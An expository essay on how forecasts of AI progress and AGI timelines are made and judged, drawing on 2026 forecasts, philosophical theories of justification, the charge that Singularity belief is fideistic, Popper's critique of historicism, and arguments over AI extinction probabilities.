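# What justifies a forecast of AI progress, and how such forecasts are judged

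## What an AI forecast claims, and what it means for it to be justified

An AI forecast is a claim about what AI will be able to do, or what effects it will have, by some future date. The forecaster gives a date or a probability and claims that the evidence supports it. Research groups, survey panels, company executives and public forecasting sites publish such forecasts. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most or all cognitive work as well as people do. Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, and some people choose careers based on them. They have to decide how much to trust a forecast before anyone can check whether it was right.

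### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of a score on a fixed test are the easiest to check. For example, Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has a question on the highest score any AI will reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Anyone will be able to look up the answer in January 2027. A copy of the Metaculus question list on Longterm Wiki, made no later than April 2026, shows an estimate of 91.4 out of 100 from 724 forecasters.

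Other forecasts concern the length of task an AI can handle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected the best horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

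METR's tasks come from a benchmark and have answers that a machine can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal use of AI that real work is messier and that the tasks AI finishes there are much shorter. If he is right, a forecast of METR's number could be exactly right and still mislead an employer who took it for a forecast about office work.

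AGI is harder to pin down, and each forecaster has to choose a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a strict one, which requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND's staff checked, requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A vague idea of AGI can still be useful. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, though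 once they climb into the haze they may not agree on when they entered. Ord thinks AI is already in the haze.

Forecasts can also concern economic effects. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used company revenue as one way of predicting when AI would automate coding. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The group expected that growth to slow, and its median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue can change for reasons other than capability, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve paying customers.

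Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, because years could pass between them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi gives a longer list of what people mean when they talk about how long is left, from the first system with a particular ability, through the point where human decisions stop mattering, to everyone being dead.

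### Probabilities, medians and the rule for settling the question

A 30% chance of some AI milestone by 2028 is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly the forecaster expects the milestone on a scale from 0 to 100%. It cannot be the frequency of that event, because 2028 will happen only once. In betting terms, someone who sincerely holds 30% should think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the milestone arrives in time and nothing if it doesn't.

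IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It* explains that people in the field use "timeline" to mean their answer to when AGI will come. The answer is often a single year, but it summarizes (or should summarize) a probability distribution over future dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, with the other 50% covering the chance that it arrives later or never.

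The median of a forecast can differ from its most likely year. Ord discusses a curve that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of the event by then, and his median was 2030. The middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most people who heard only "2030" would expect the event within about a year of that date, and would think the forecast had failed if it hadn't happened by 2031.

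A forecast also needs resolution criteria, a written rule for which observation will count as the event having happened. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the best-known AGI question. Its criteria include a robotics requirement and a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. A copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, resolves when the first of three things happens: a direct demonstration that one system meets every criterion, a confident and credible statement by its developers that it can, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he picks. Forecasters on this version are therefore partly predicting what an AI company will be willing to announce. The Forecasting Research Institute's question also depends on opinion, because it resolves when more than half of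 the institute's own panel agree that AGI exists.

Those rules are imperfect, but they are better than none. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ended its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in a Korean post, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), that the report never defines AGI. The report grades its own predictions every year, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest. But "AGI 2027" has no stated conditions, so in December 2027 its defenders and critics could each use the same facts to claim they were right.

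### Where forecasts stood in 2026

The newest of the prominent forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest revision, dated 10 November 2026. It predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This means, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the best human researchers with no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

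| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then |
| Metaculus, as copied by Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | First general AI system, robotics included | Estimate of September 2032 |

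The three rows give forecasts of different events. A company could replace its researchers with AI while robots still fail the Metaculus criteria, and before any product outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation at an acceptable price. The dates of the forecasts also matter, because both the panel's forecast and the Metaculus estimate predate the METR report that led Lifland and colleagues to revise theirs in the autumn. Such estimates can also move later. In February 2025 the Metaculus median was April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between 2026 and 2038. Thirteen months later, the median was more than two years further out.

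Still, definitions explain only part of the gap. On ability alone, beating the top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder standard roughly even odds of being met before 2028. The institute's median expert put the chance of reaching the easier one by 2039 at only a quarter, even assuming it is reached this century. The panel's extra conditions on cost and commercial availability must explain some of this difference, as must the half-year between the forecasts. The rest looks like disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues report more generally that people with similar training, looking at the same data inside the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions.

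The experts on the institute's panel do not agree much more closely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Zvi, who takes the prospect of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%.

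### Being right and being justified

Suppose someone draws a year from a hat and predicts that AGI will arrive that year. Even if it does, nobody had any reason to believe the forecast. A forecaster can also collect the available evidence, reason carefully from it, and still be wrong.

The AI Futures Project provided a possible example of the second kind within three months. Its August 2026 update estimated the date of automated coding separately from coding speed-ups, revenue and METR's time horizons. The three dates were close together, which the group found mildly encouraging. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. A speed-up that large, that soon, had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their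 August distributions.

The model predicted this result poorly, but one miss of that size proves little because events with a 4% chance happen about one time in twenty-five. METR's estimate was also so imprecise that METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3.

Whether the August forecast was justified depends on how the group used the evidence it had at the time. Zvi makes this kind of criticism when he complains that many of the people who moved their timelines after METR's report were only catching up, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. His criticism would hold even if their dates had turned out to be accurate.

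The charge fits one of the two main philosophical accounts of justification, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in "Evidentialism" (1985): a belief is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence that person has at that time. Later evidence makes no difference. A probability fits the evidence when it is neither higher nor lower than the evidence supports, so a forecast of 90% based on thin evidence is unjustified even if the event occurs. The AI Futures Project had the kind of evidence Zvi has in mind. In April, the group noted in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and it chose not to give their views much weight. An evidentialist would ask whether that was reasonable given what the group knew, including those researchers' possible bias and the many other researchers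 with longer timelines.

Alvin Goldman had given a different answer, known as reliabilism, in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). On his account, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Ordinary perception and good memory qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. Because good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions, Goldman requires only that reasoning usually produce true conclusions when its premises are true. Forecasting models need this allowance too, because a model can calculate correctly and still put AGI in the wrong decade if its assumed growth rate is wrong.

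A reader who applies evidentialism to an AI forecast looks for stated grounds, and one who applies reliabilism looks for a tested method, because readers have only published reasons and results to go on. The theories themselves require less, since an evidentialist requires only that the forecaster have the evidence, and a process can be reliable before anybody tests it. For probabilities, "usually right" means roughly that the things a good forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

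### A forecaster who cannot explain her number

Suppose a woman has given probabilities for several hundred questions about AI over ten years, and they have closely matched the outcomes. She now gives a 60% chance that some AI will pass a particular test by the end of 2028. She has no model, and she can't name a fact that moved her from 50% to 60%.

A reliabilist can call her 60% forecast justified, provided that the process that produced it is reliable. An evidentialist would call it justified only if she has evidence for it. If she has never looked at her past results and can point to nothing else, she seems to have none, and the forecast is unjustified however good it is. Laurence BonJour raised a similar objection to reliabilism in 1980, using the example of a clairvoyant who has no reason to think he has the power, or even that such a power exists. The clairvoyant's beliefs are true,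 but from his own perspective this is an accident, and BonJour concluded that holding them is irrational.

Most of the disagreement goes away once the woman's results are known. Several hundred scored forecasts are good evidence that her next forecast deserves trust, so a ministry that has seen the scores can reasonably use her 60% without an explanation. But it would need the explanation later, when something changed in AI and it had to judge whether the 60% still held.

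Real forecasters sometimes make adjustments they can only partly explain. Eli Lifland wrote in the August update that he had distrusted the model behind *AI 2027*, which put a superhuman coder at December 2028, and had instinctively moved his own median to 2030. He could say why he chose a later date (the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found) but not why he added about two years rather than one or four. By August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, and he moved his new forecast later as well, though by less. Then METR's report came out, and his median for the superhuman AI researcher dropped from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland's favorable view of one adjustment, formed before either date had arrived, is much weaker evidence for his judgment than several hundred scored forecasts would be.

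Even with several hundred, it would be unclear which process to judge, because any forecast can be described as the product of many. Conee and Feldman later made this a standard objection to reliabilism. The woman's 60% came from her hunches, from her hunches about AI, and from her hunches about test results two years off, and these may have quite different success rates. AI systems that make forecasts raise the same problem in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems of about a year earlier on conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse. The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows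 AI down.

No forecaster has a track record of predicting AGI, because AGI has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The existing results come from related questions, about benchmark scores or next year's models, and using them to support a forecast of AGI requires an argument that success on those questions carries over. That argument needs its own grounds, so even a reliabilist who defends a date for AGI has to give reasons.

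## What separates a forecast from prophecy or faith

Some critics think people who expect human-level AI have no such reasons and believe in it on faith. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the most careful case for this in "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. By "the Singularity" they mean the arrival of machines vastly more intelligent than people. Fideism is the view that people ought to believe certain things despite little or no evidence. Kierkegaard defended it in religion, but few people would accept it as a basis for engineering or government policy.

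### The fideism argument

The Bringsjords and Bello compare the Singularity with Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. Both would matter enormously if real, both are far from the present in time, and nobody alive can see either. Without calling the Singularity supernatural, they argue that a belief about such an event needs a basis, and they recognise only three. A rationalist requires a valid deductive argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. An empiricist requires direct perception of the event. They class everyone else as fideists, people who believe on faith.

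They grade premises on a scale devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. At its midpoint, the considerations for and against a proposition balance. Above that, a proposition can be probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or certain. They hold that even the most lenient rationalist needs every premise to be at least probable.

The argument they test comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who refined it in 2010:

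1. Humans will create AI at the human level.
2. If there is human-level AI, it will create AI above the human level.
3. If there is AI above the human level, it will create superintelligence.

The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence. The Bringsjords and Bello accept that this follows from the premises, but they mainly attack the claim that humans will create human-level AI.

Human-level AI isn't certain, they argue, because one can suppose without contradiction that human brains compute things no ordinary computer can. If that were so, and engineers could build only ordinary computers, AI would never reach the human level. Nobody has shown the supposition to be wrong, so human-level AI isn't beyond reasonable doubt either. It also isn't evident, because nobody could see it approaching. In 2012 a sharp toddler handled language far better than any computer, and no machine could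 write a program to compute a function from its mathematical description, even for the simple functions taught in a first programming class.

The remaining possibility is that human-level AI is merely probable. The Bringsjords and Bello trace AI back to Aristotle's logic and find it unpromising that, after two thousand years, machines still solved problems worse than a mediocre novice. They admit that this "isn't much of an argument", but they also argue that anyone who says machines will probably surpass human intelligence must know how the two would differ. They take this to mean knowing what the machines could compute that people can't. They searched the writings of believers for this and found nothing. They conclude by elimination that believers in the Singularity are fideists, although the Singularity might still happen.

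The elimination fails even if every earlier step is right. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), an abstract for the same project, describes rationalism, empiricism and fideism as views about how people ought to form beliefs. Good and Chalmers plainly thought they ought to have an argument, because they gave one. If one of its premises is weak, they argued badly, but they are still rationalists and not fideists.

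The remaining claim is that human-level AI was improbable on the evidence of the time. The evidence has since changed. Language models now converse fluently and write the kind of programs taught in introductory classes, which removes the main observations against those who believed in 2012. It doesn't show that their belief was justified, because they didn't have this evidence. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the Singularity, wrote in a reply printed with the chapter that the programming test sounded achievable with the computers of the day. In another reply, the futurist Michael Anissimov objected that cognitive scientists broadly accept that an ordinary computer could in principle do what the brain does.

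The demand for an account of superhuman intelligence is too strong. A racehorse breeder can predict faster horses without knowing which muscles will improve. Vinge suggested that a machine equal to a person but running much faster would already be superhuman in a weak sense, though the Bringsjords and Bello dismissed mere speed as uninteresting. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by defining AGI through performance at work, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, because people can check that without a theory of intelligence. But the Bringsjords and Bello's objection still applies to a forecaster who gives no definition, because nobody could tell whether her prediction had come true.

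Their framework also fits forecasts poorly because it is about whether someone may believe a proposition outright. Suppose human-level AI has a 70% chance, and each of two later steps has a 70% chance once the step before it has happened. Every premise is probable, but the whole sequence has a chance of only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A lenient rationalist could follow the rules and end up believing something that is less likely than not by her own argument. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 10% chance this decade doesn't believe it will arrive this decade, so the charge of fideism doesn't apply to her, but her estimate needs support just as a higher one would.

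The three premises also contain no dates. Chalmers had written that human-level AI would come "before long", meaning within centuries, but the Bringsjords and Bello left that phrase out. Accepting every premise would give someone no reason to expect superintelligence in 2030 rather than 2130.

### The comparison with religion

In the same volume, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticises futurists who promise that people will live on as software. She compares their language to that of theologians. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and St Anselm said much the same about the light in which God dwells. The futurists also promise bliss that nobody can yet imagine, as the medieval rabbi Maimonides did in describing the world to come.

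Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, which could in principle move from a brain to a computer. But he concedes that a software copy made while he was still alive would not be him. Proudfoot thinks this concession refutes his theory. She compares his keeping the theory anyway to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding.

This criticism does not depend on any comparison with religion, because it is about whether Kurzweil follows his own evidence. However, it concerns the survival of persons, and a reader could accept all of it and still expect human-level AI by 2029, as Kurzweil does. Proudfoot's complaint about unimaginable bliss applies more widely, because a prediction can't be scored if nobody can say what the predicted state would be like.

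Other writers focus on where the belief came from. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, claims in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that expectations of transcendent machines and uploaded minds result from Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson trace the structure of ideas held by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to particular texts, including the Book of Revelation. The anthropologist Beth Singler finds that religious stories return even in openly atheist communities that regard religion as the opposite of the rationality they want to perfect.

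In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) describes a six-step pattern in stories about the end of the world: a corrupted present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. Thelot finds the same steps in talk about AGI, with lost jobs as the suffering and AI safety researchers as the rescuers, and infers from the similarity that warnings about AI matter more as an expression of old anxieties than for policy.

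True warnings can fit the pattern too. In the 1970s chemists warned that industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. A hole opened over Antarctica, the danger became global, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. Ignoring the chemists because their story resembled the Book of Revelation would have been a serious mistake. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which people expected apocalyptic events, which is a better argument because a long run of failures is some evidence. But most of those predictions rested on scripture or visions, so their failure is little evidence against predictions based on measurements of computers.

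Researchers may also find similarities between talk of AI and religion partly because of how they search for them. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) pair the Singularity with the apocalypse, AGI with the Holy Grail, and experts' warnings about AI with prophecies. They gathered 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "AGI prophecy" and "pray to AI", and took the religious language they found as confirmation that their theme had arisen naturally among users. But a search for those phrases will find religious language however rare it is. The study shows that some people talk about AI this way, but it can't show how many do or whether anyone's forecast lacks support.

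A belief can have an unflattering origin and still be well supported. Kepler looked for simple laws of planetary motion partly because he thought God had designed the heavens geometrically. Astronomers accepted his laws because they matched the observed positions of the planets, and an atheist can check them. Proudfoot suggests that hope for software immortality relieves the fear of death, but she adds in a footnote that this doesn't falsify the Singularity hypothesis. Anissimov replies to the Bringsjords and Bello that doubters start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards, but even if he is right about the feeling, he still has to answer the arguments.

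A forecaster's motives matter when readers have only the forecaster's word. If someone would have predicted AGI by 2030 whatever had happened in AI, because they long for it or because their company needs investors, their prediction carries no information about AI. Once they publish their data and calculations, readers can examine those and largely ignore their motives.

### Popper on prediction and prophecy

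The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished science from prophecy by the logical form of the claim. In his 1948 address "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", he pointed out that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional, such as that water will boil if someone heats the kettle enough. The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes this as the difference between "if you want A, do B", which people can test by doing B, and "A will happen".

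Popper criticized what he called historicism, the idea that history follows laws that can be used to predict where it is headed. He had mainly Marxism in mind. In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), the machine-learning engineer Christian Perone applies this criticism to Kurzweil. Perone objects to presenting Kurzweil's predictions as scientific results based on supposed exponential laws, though he doesn't dispute the predictions themselves and considers them worth discussing.

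Popper did allow scientists to make some unconditional predictions. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can tell the patient that a rash will follow, because she knows both the conditional rule and that its condition holds. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated from outside disturbance and repeats the same motions, and human society has neither property. The AI industry also lacks both, since it depends on investors, chip factories and governments, and its products keep changing.

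A dated forecast of AGI contains at least two claims: that AGI will arrive by the date if certain conditions hold, and that they will hold. A forecaster can give a probability for each. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will deliberately slow AI down, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 if they do and a 50% chance if they don't. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Someone who disagrees can then say whether they disagree about the technology or the politics. The AI Futures Project's dates cover only the first claim, about when AGI will arrive if the conditions hold.

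Vague conditions can also make a forecast impossible to prove wrong. Mises Wire, the institute's magazine, mentions an objection that Marx's predictions were conditional. If so, a Marxist has to say what the conditions were before anyone can tell whether capitalism's survival counts against the predictions. Similarly, a forecaster who says that AGI will arrive by 2030 "if progress continues" can explain any failure by saying that progress didn't continue, unless she specifies what continued progress would look like.

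### Whether anyone can predict discoveries

Popper made a more ambitious argument in a preface he added to *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, summarised it: the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

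The argument seems to apply especially strongly to AI, because progress in AI depends on discoveries, such as better training methods. Nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, so nobody can predict the course of AI. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a passage in which Popper limits his conclusion, saying he has ruled out prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events. An economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. That exception does little to help AI forecasters, because they are predicting one of the things that new knowledge influences most.

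Popper's argument is strong when applied to the content of future discoveries. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre borrowed it and imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person would have to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and so would already have invented the wheel. Similarly, anyone who could write down the training method that will matter most in 2030 could use it today.

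A forecaster can predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. If a friend finishes the crossword every day, I might be confident that she'll finish tomorrow's, even though I don't know any of the answers. Most AI forecasts are like this. For example, a forecast that some model will reach a given score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, doesn't describe the methods its developers will use.

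Rates can also be predictable because many separate surprises partly cancel out. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year but can estimate how many will, because fires have many separate causes. If AI improves through hundreds of small discoveries, the overall pace could be steady even if each discovery is a surprise. Several older technologies improved at fairly steady rates for decades, although nobody foresaw the inventions responsible. Some AI progress also comes from buying more chips and running them for longer, which a forecaster can estimate from orders and construction plans.

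So Popper's premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is true of what people will discover, but the pace of discovery is often predictable. Pace is harder to predict in two situations. One is when progress depends on a single missing idea. If current methods can never produce AGI, benchmark scores may keep rising smoothly for years without AGI arriving, and the date depends on when somebody has an idea that nobody can yet describe. People who expect AGI soon usually doubt that any such idea is missing, which is perhaps their most important disagreement with the sceptics.

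The other situation arises when discoveries change the pace of later discoveries. A possible example is the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project had thought very unlikely so soon. An insurer would have a similar problem if each fire made the remaining houses more likely to burn.

Popper also distinguished laws from trends in the book, and this distinction seems to me more useful against AI forecasts than his argument about future knowledge. A population may grow for centuries and then stop growing within a decade because its growth depended on conditions, such as food supply, that changed. He thought historicists mistook trends for laws and so forgot to ask what kept the trends going. An AI forecaster can answer him by naming the conditions her trend depends on, such as rising investment and enough electricity, and saying why she expects them to last.

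### The marks of a forecast

These arguments suggest four things to look for in a forecast. Given Popper's objection to unfalsifiable conditions, the forecaster should say what would count against her forecast. She should also give grounds that other people can check, which follows from the fideism argument. Kurzweil's treatment of his theory of persons shows why she should change her mind when the evidence changes. And because hopes and financial interests can shape what people predict, a forecast shouldn't rest on the forecaster's authority alone.

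A religious prophecy can have some of these marks. William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. He gave a date, so everyone could see if he was wrong, and he published the calculation, so anyone could check the arithmetic. After the date passed, his followers adopted a new one, 22 October 1844. But Miller had no evidence that numbers in the Book of Daniel predict events in the nineteenth century. Checkable grounds must therefore include a reason to think the data bear on the event. Changing with evidence must also include reconsidering a method that failed, not just choosing a later date.

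Real AI forecasts have these marks in different combinations. Suppose the head of an AI laboratory tells an interviewer that AGI will arrive in 2028, without defining AGI or giving reasons. He has given a date, but he can decide afterwards what counts as AGI. Listeners have only his authority to rely on, and he may benefit if investors believe him. He may also know more than his listeners do, because he has seen models that his company hasn't released. His statement is some evidence about AI, like testimony from a witness with a stake in the case. He could make it a forecast worth relying on by defining AGI and letting an independent group examine the results behind his confidence.

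The proven forecaster who gives an unexplained 60% offers no more reasons than he does, but she is in a better position. Unlike an oracle, she has scores that anyone can inspect, and a run of bad ones would give readers grounds to stop trusting her.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and traders often read the price as a probability. The contract's rules define the event, the price can move within minutes of news, and it isn't any one person's forecast. But the price comes with no explanation. A move from 30 to 40 cents might reflect a leaked test result or buying by one wealthy enthusiast, and an outsider often can't tell which.

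Kurzweil gives much better grounds. He publishes graphs of computing power and other quantities over many decades, and anyone can check the data or extrapolate from them differently. Eden and colleagues call the general reasoning the Argument from Acceleration: technological progress has long been accelerating, and there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. The argument depends mostly on those reasons, since without them Kurzweil has only a trend of the kind Popper warned about. A critic also needs to ask whether more computing power brings human-level intelligence, which no graph of computing power can establish.

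One of Kurzweil's dates is easier to test than the other. He expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and judges can run such a test, though they may argue about the rules. For about 2045 he predicts change so profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history", and people could argue indefinitely about whether that had happened. He has kept both dates for about two decades. He may be stubborn, or the evidence may have arrived as he expected, which would give him no reason to change them. To tell which, a reader would need to know what Kurzweil thought would have happened by now if he were wrong.

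A sceptic who says that AGI is "not for decades" is also making a forecast. If she means that the chance of AGI within twenty years is very small, she needs evidence for that as much as Kurzweil does for 2029. People often treat her view as the cautious default and ask her for less evidence. She can also make it hard to refute by deciding that whatever machines achieve isn't real intelligence. The Bringsjords and Bello deserve some credit for naming things that machines couldn't do in 2012, which let later readers see that part of their case had weakened. A sceptic today could do the same by naming a task she expects AI to fail at in 2028 and saying how far her view would shift if it succeeded.

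### Where the marks conflict

Choosing between Kurzweil's graphs and the proven forecaster's 60% means deciding whether visible reasons matter more than a good record. Her record is probably the better guide on questions like those she has answered before, since plausible reasoning about the future often goes wrong. No such record exists for the arrival of AGI, so a reader has more need to see the reasons.

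The best available evidence is also sometimes evidence that readers can't check. The companies building the next generation of AI often have the most informative facts about it. An outsider who shows all her work but uses only public data can be months behind an insider who can't share his evidence. Readers who ignore the insider lose useful information, but those who believe him outright are relying on authority.

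A forecaster who updates often can be hard to hold accountable. If she revises her date every month, her latest version will always look reasonable in light of recent news, even on the day before the event. Keeping a dated record of every version and scoring them all prevents a good forecast in December from hiding a poor one in January.

A crude forecast can be easier to prove wrong than a careful one. "AGI will arrive in 2027", with a definition attached, is wrong if 2027 ends without it. Neither outcome can refute a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving that year. She may be describing the evidence far more honestly, but one year's result is little evidence of whether she was right to say 20%, and readers will need many more of her forecasts to judge.

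## Whether past cases can support a forecast of something new

An insurer can justify giving a driver a 4% chance of an accident next year by counting how many of thousands of similar drivers crashed. A forecaster who gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving next year has no earlier arrivals to count. She can only compare AGI with other things, such as past inventions or research projects, and others can dispute whether those are similar enough to support her number.

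In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no comparison with past cases is good enough for governments to act on an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

### The argument against extinction probabilities

Their argument has five premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to people who reasonably doubt it.
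2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by appeal to her own judgement.
3. Induction needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the event, and human extinction through AI has none.
4. Deduction needs a reliable theory of how the event would come about, and nobody has one for AI.
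5. Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster's judgement is only a hunch, and her record on other questions can't show that the hunch is accurate.

They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid impacts to illustrate what they think forecasts of AI risk lack. Nobody has seen an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are future technology and how governments will handle it, and no physical law connects those to anything already observed. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparing it with the brain,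 but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids. The estimates also don't cover whether people would lose control of AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement can't make up for the lack of comparable past cases, and cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people picked for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity, but few changed their minds. Afterwards the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anybody might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

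They think a good record on other subjects doesn't help much either. If an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, her election record would be no reason to believe her. They also calculate that it would take an enormous number of forecasts, scored in the ordinary way, to expose someone who exaggerates very rare risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrow. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction, or to companies using those forecasts in private decisions. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events. They also accept forecasts of capability milestones, and think that someone who has predicted several milestones well will probably do well on the next.

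Narayanan and Kapoor worry that some milestones mean little. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate because the question's rules required only good results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they didn't think a government could judge from exam results whether AI would replace workers.

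Forecasting a date for AGI falls between forecasting a benchmark score and forecasting extinction. If the date is wrong, people will be able to see that it was. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that we can learn nothing from past upheavals such as the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI. If they are right, that is a problem for AGI dates too.

### What the replies dispute

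Some defenders of forecasting, including a member of Metaculus's staff who replied in 2024, dispute the dismissal of judgement in premise 5. They point out that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also expose inconsistencies that phrases like "negligible" and "a bit more worrying" would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Those three numbers can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times her overall estimate.

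But someone else could hold consistent beliefs that put the risk at 10%. Numbers make it easier to see what people disagree about, but not who is right. So this reply gives forecasters a good reason to publish numbers, but it doesn't give a government grounds for restricting anyone.

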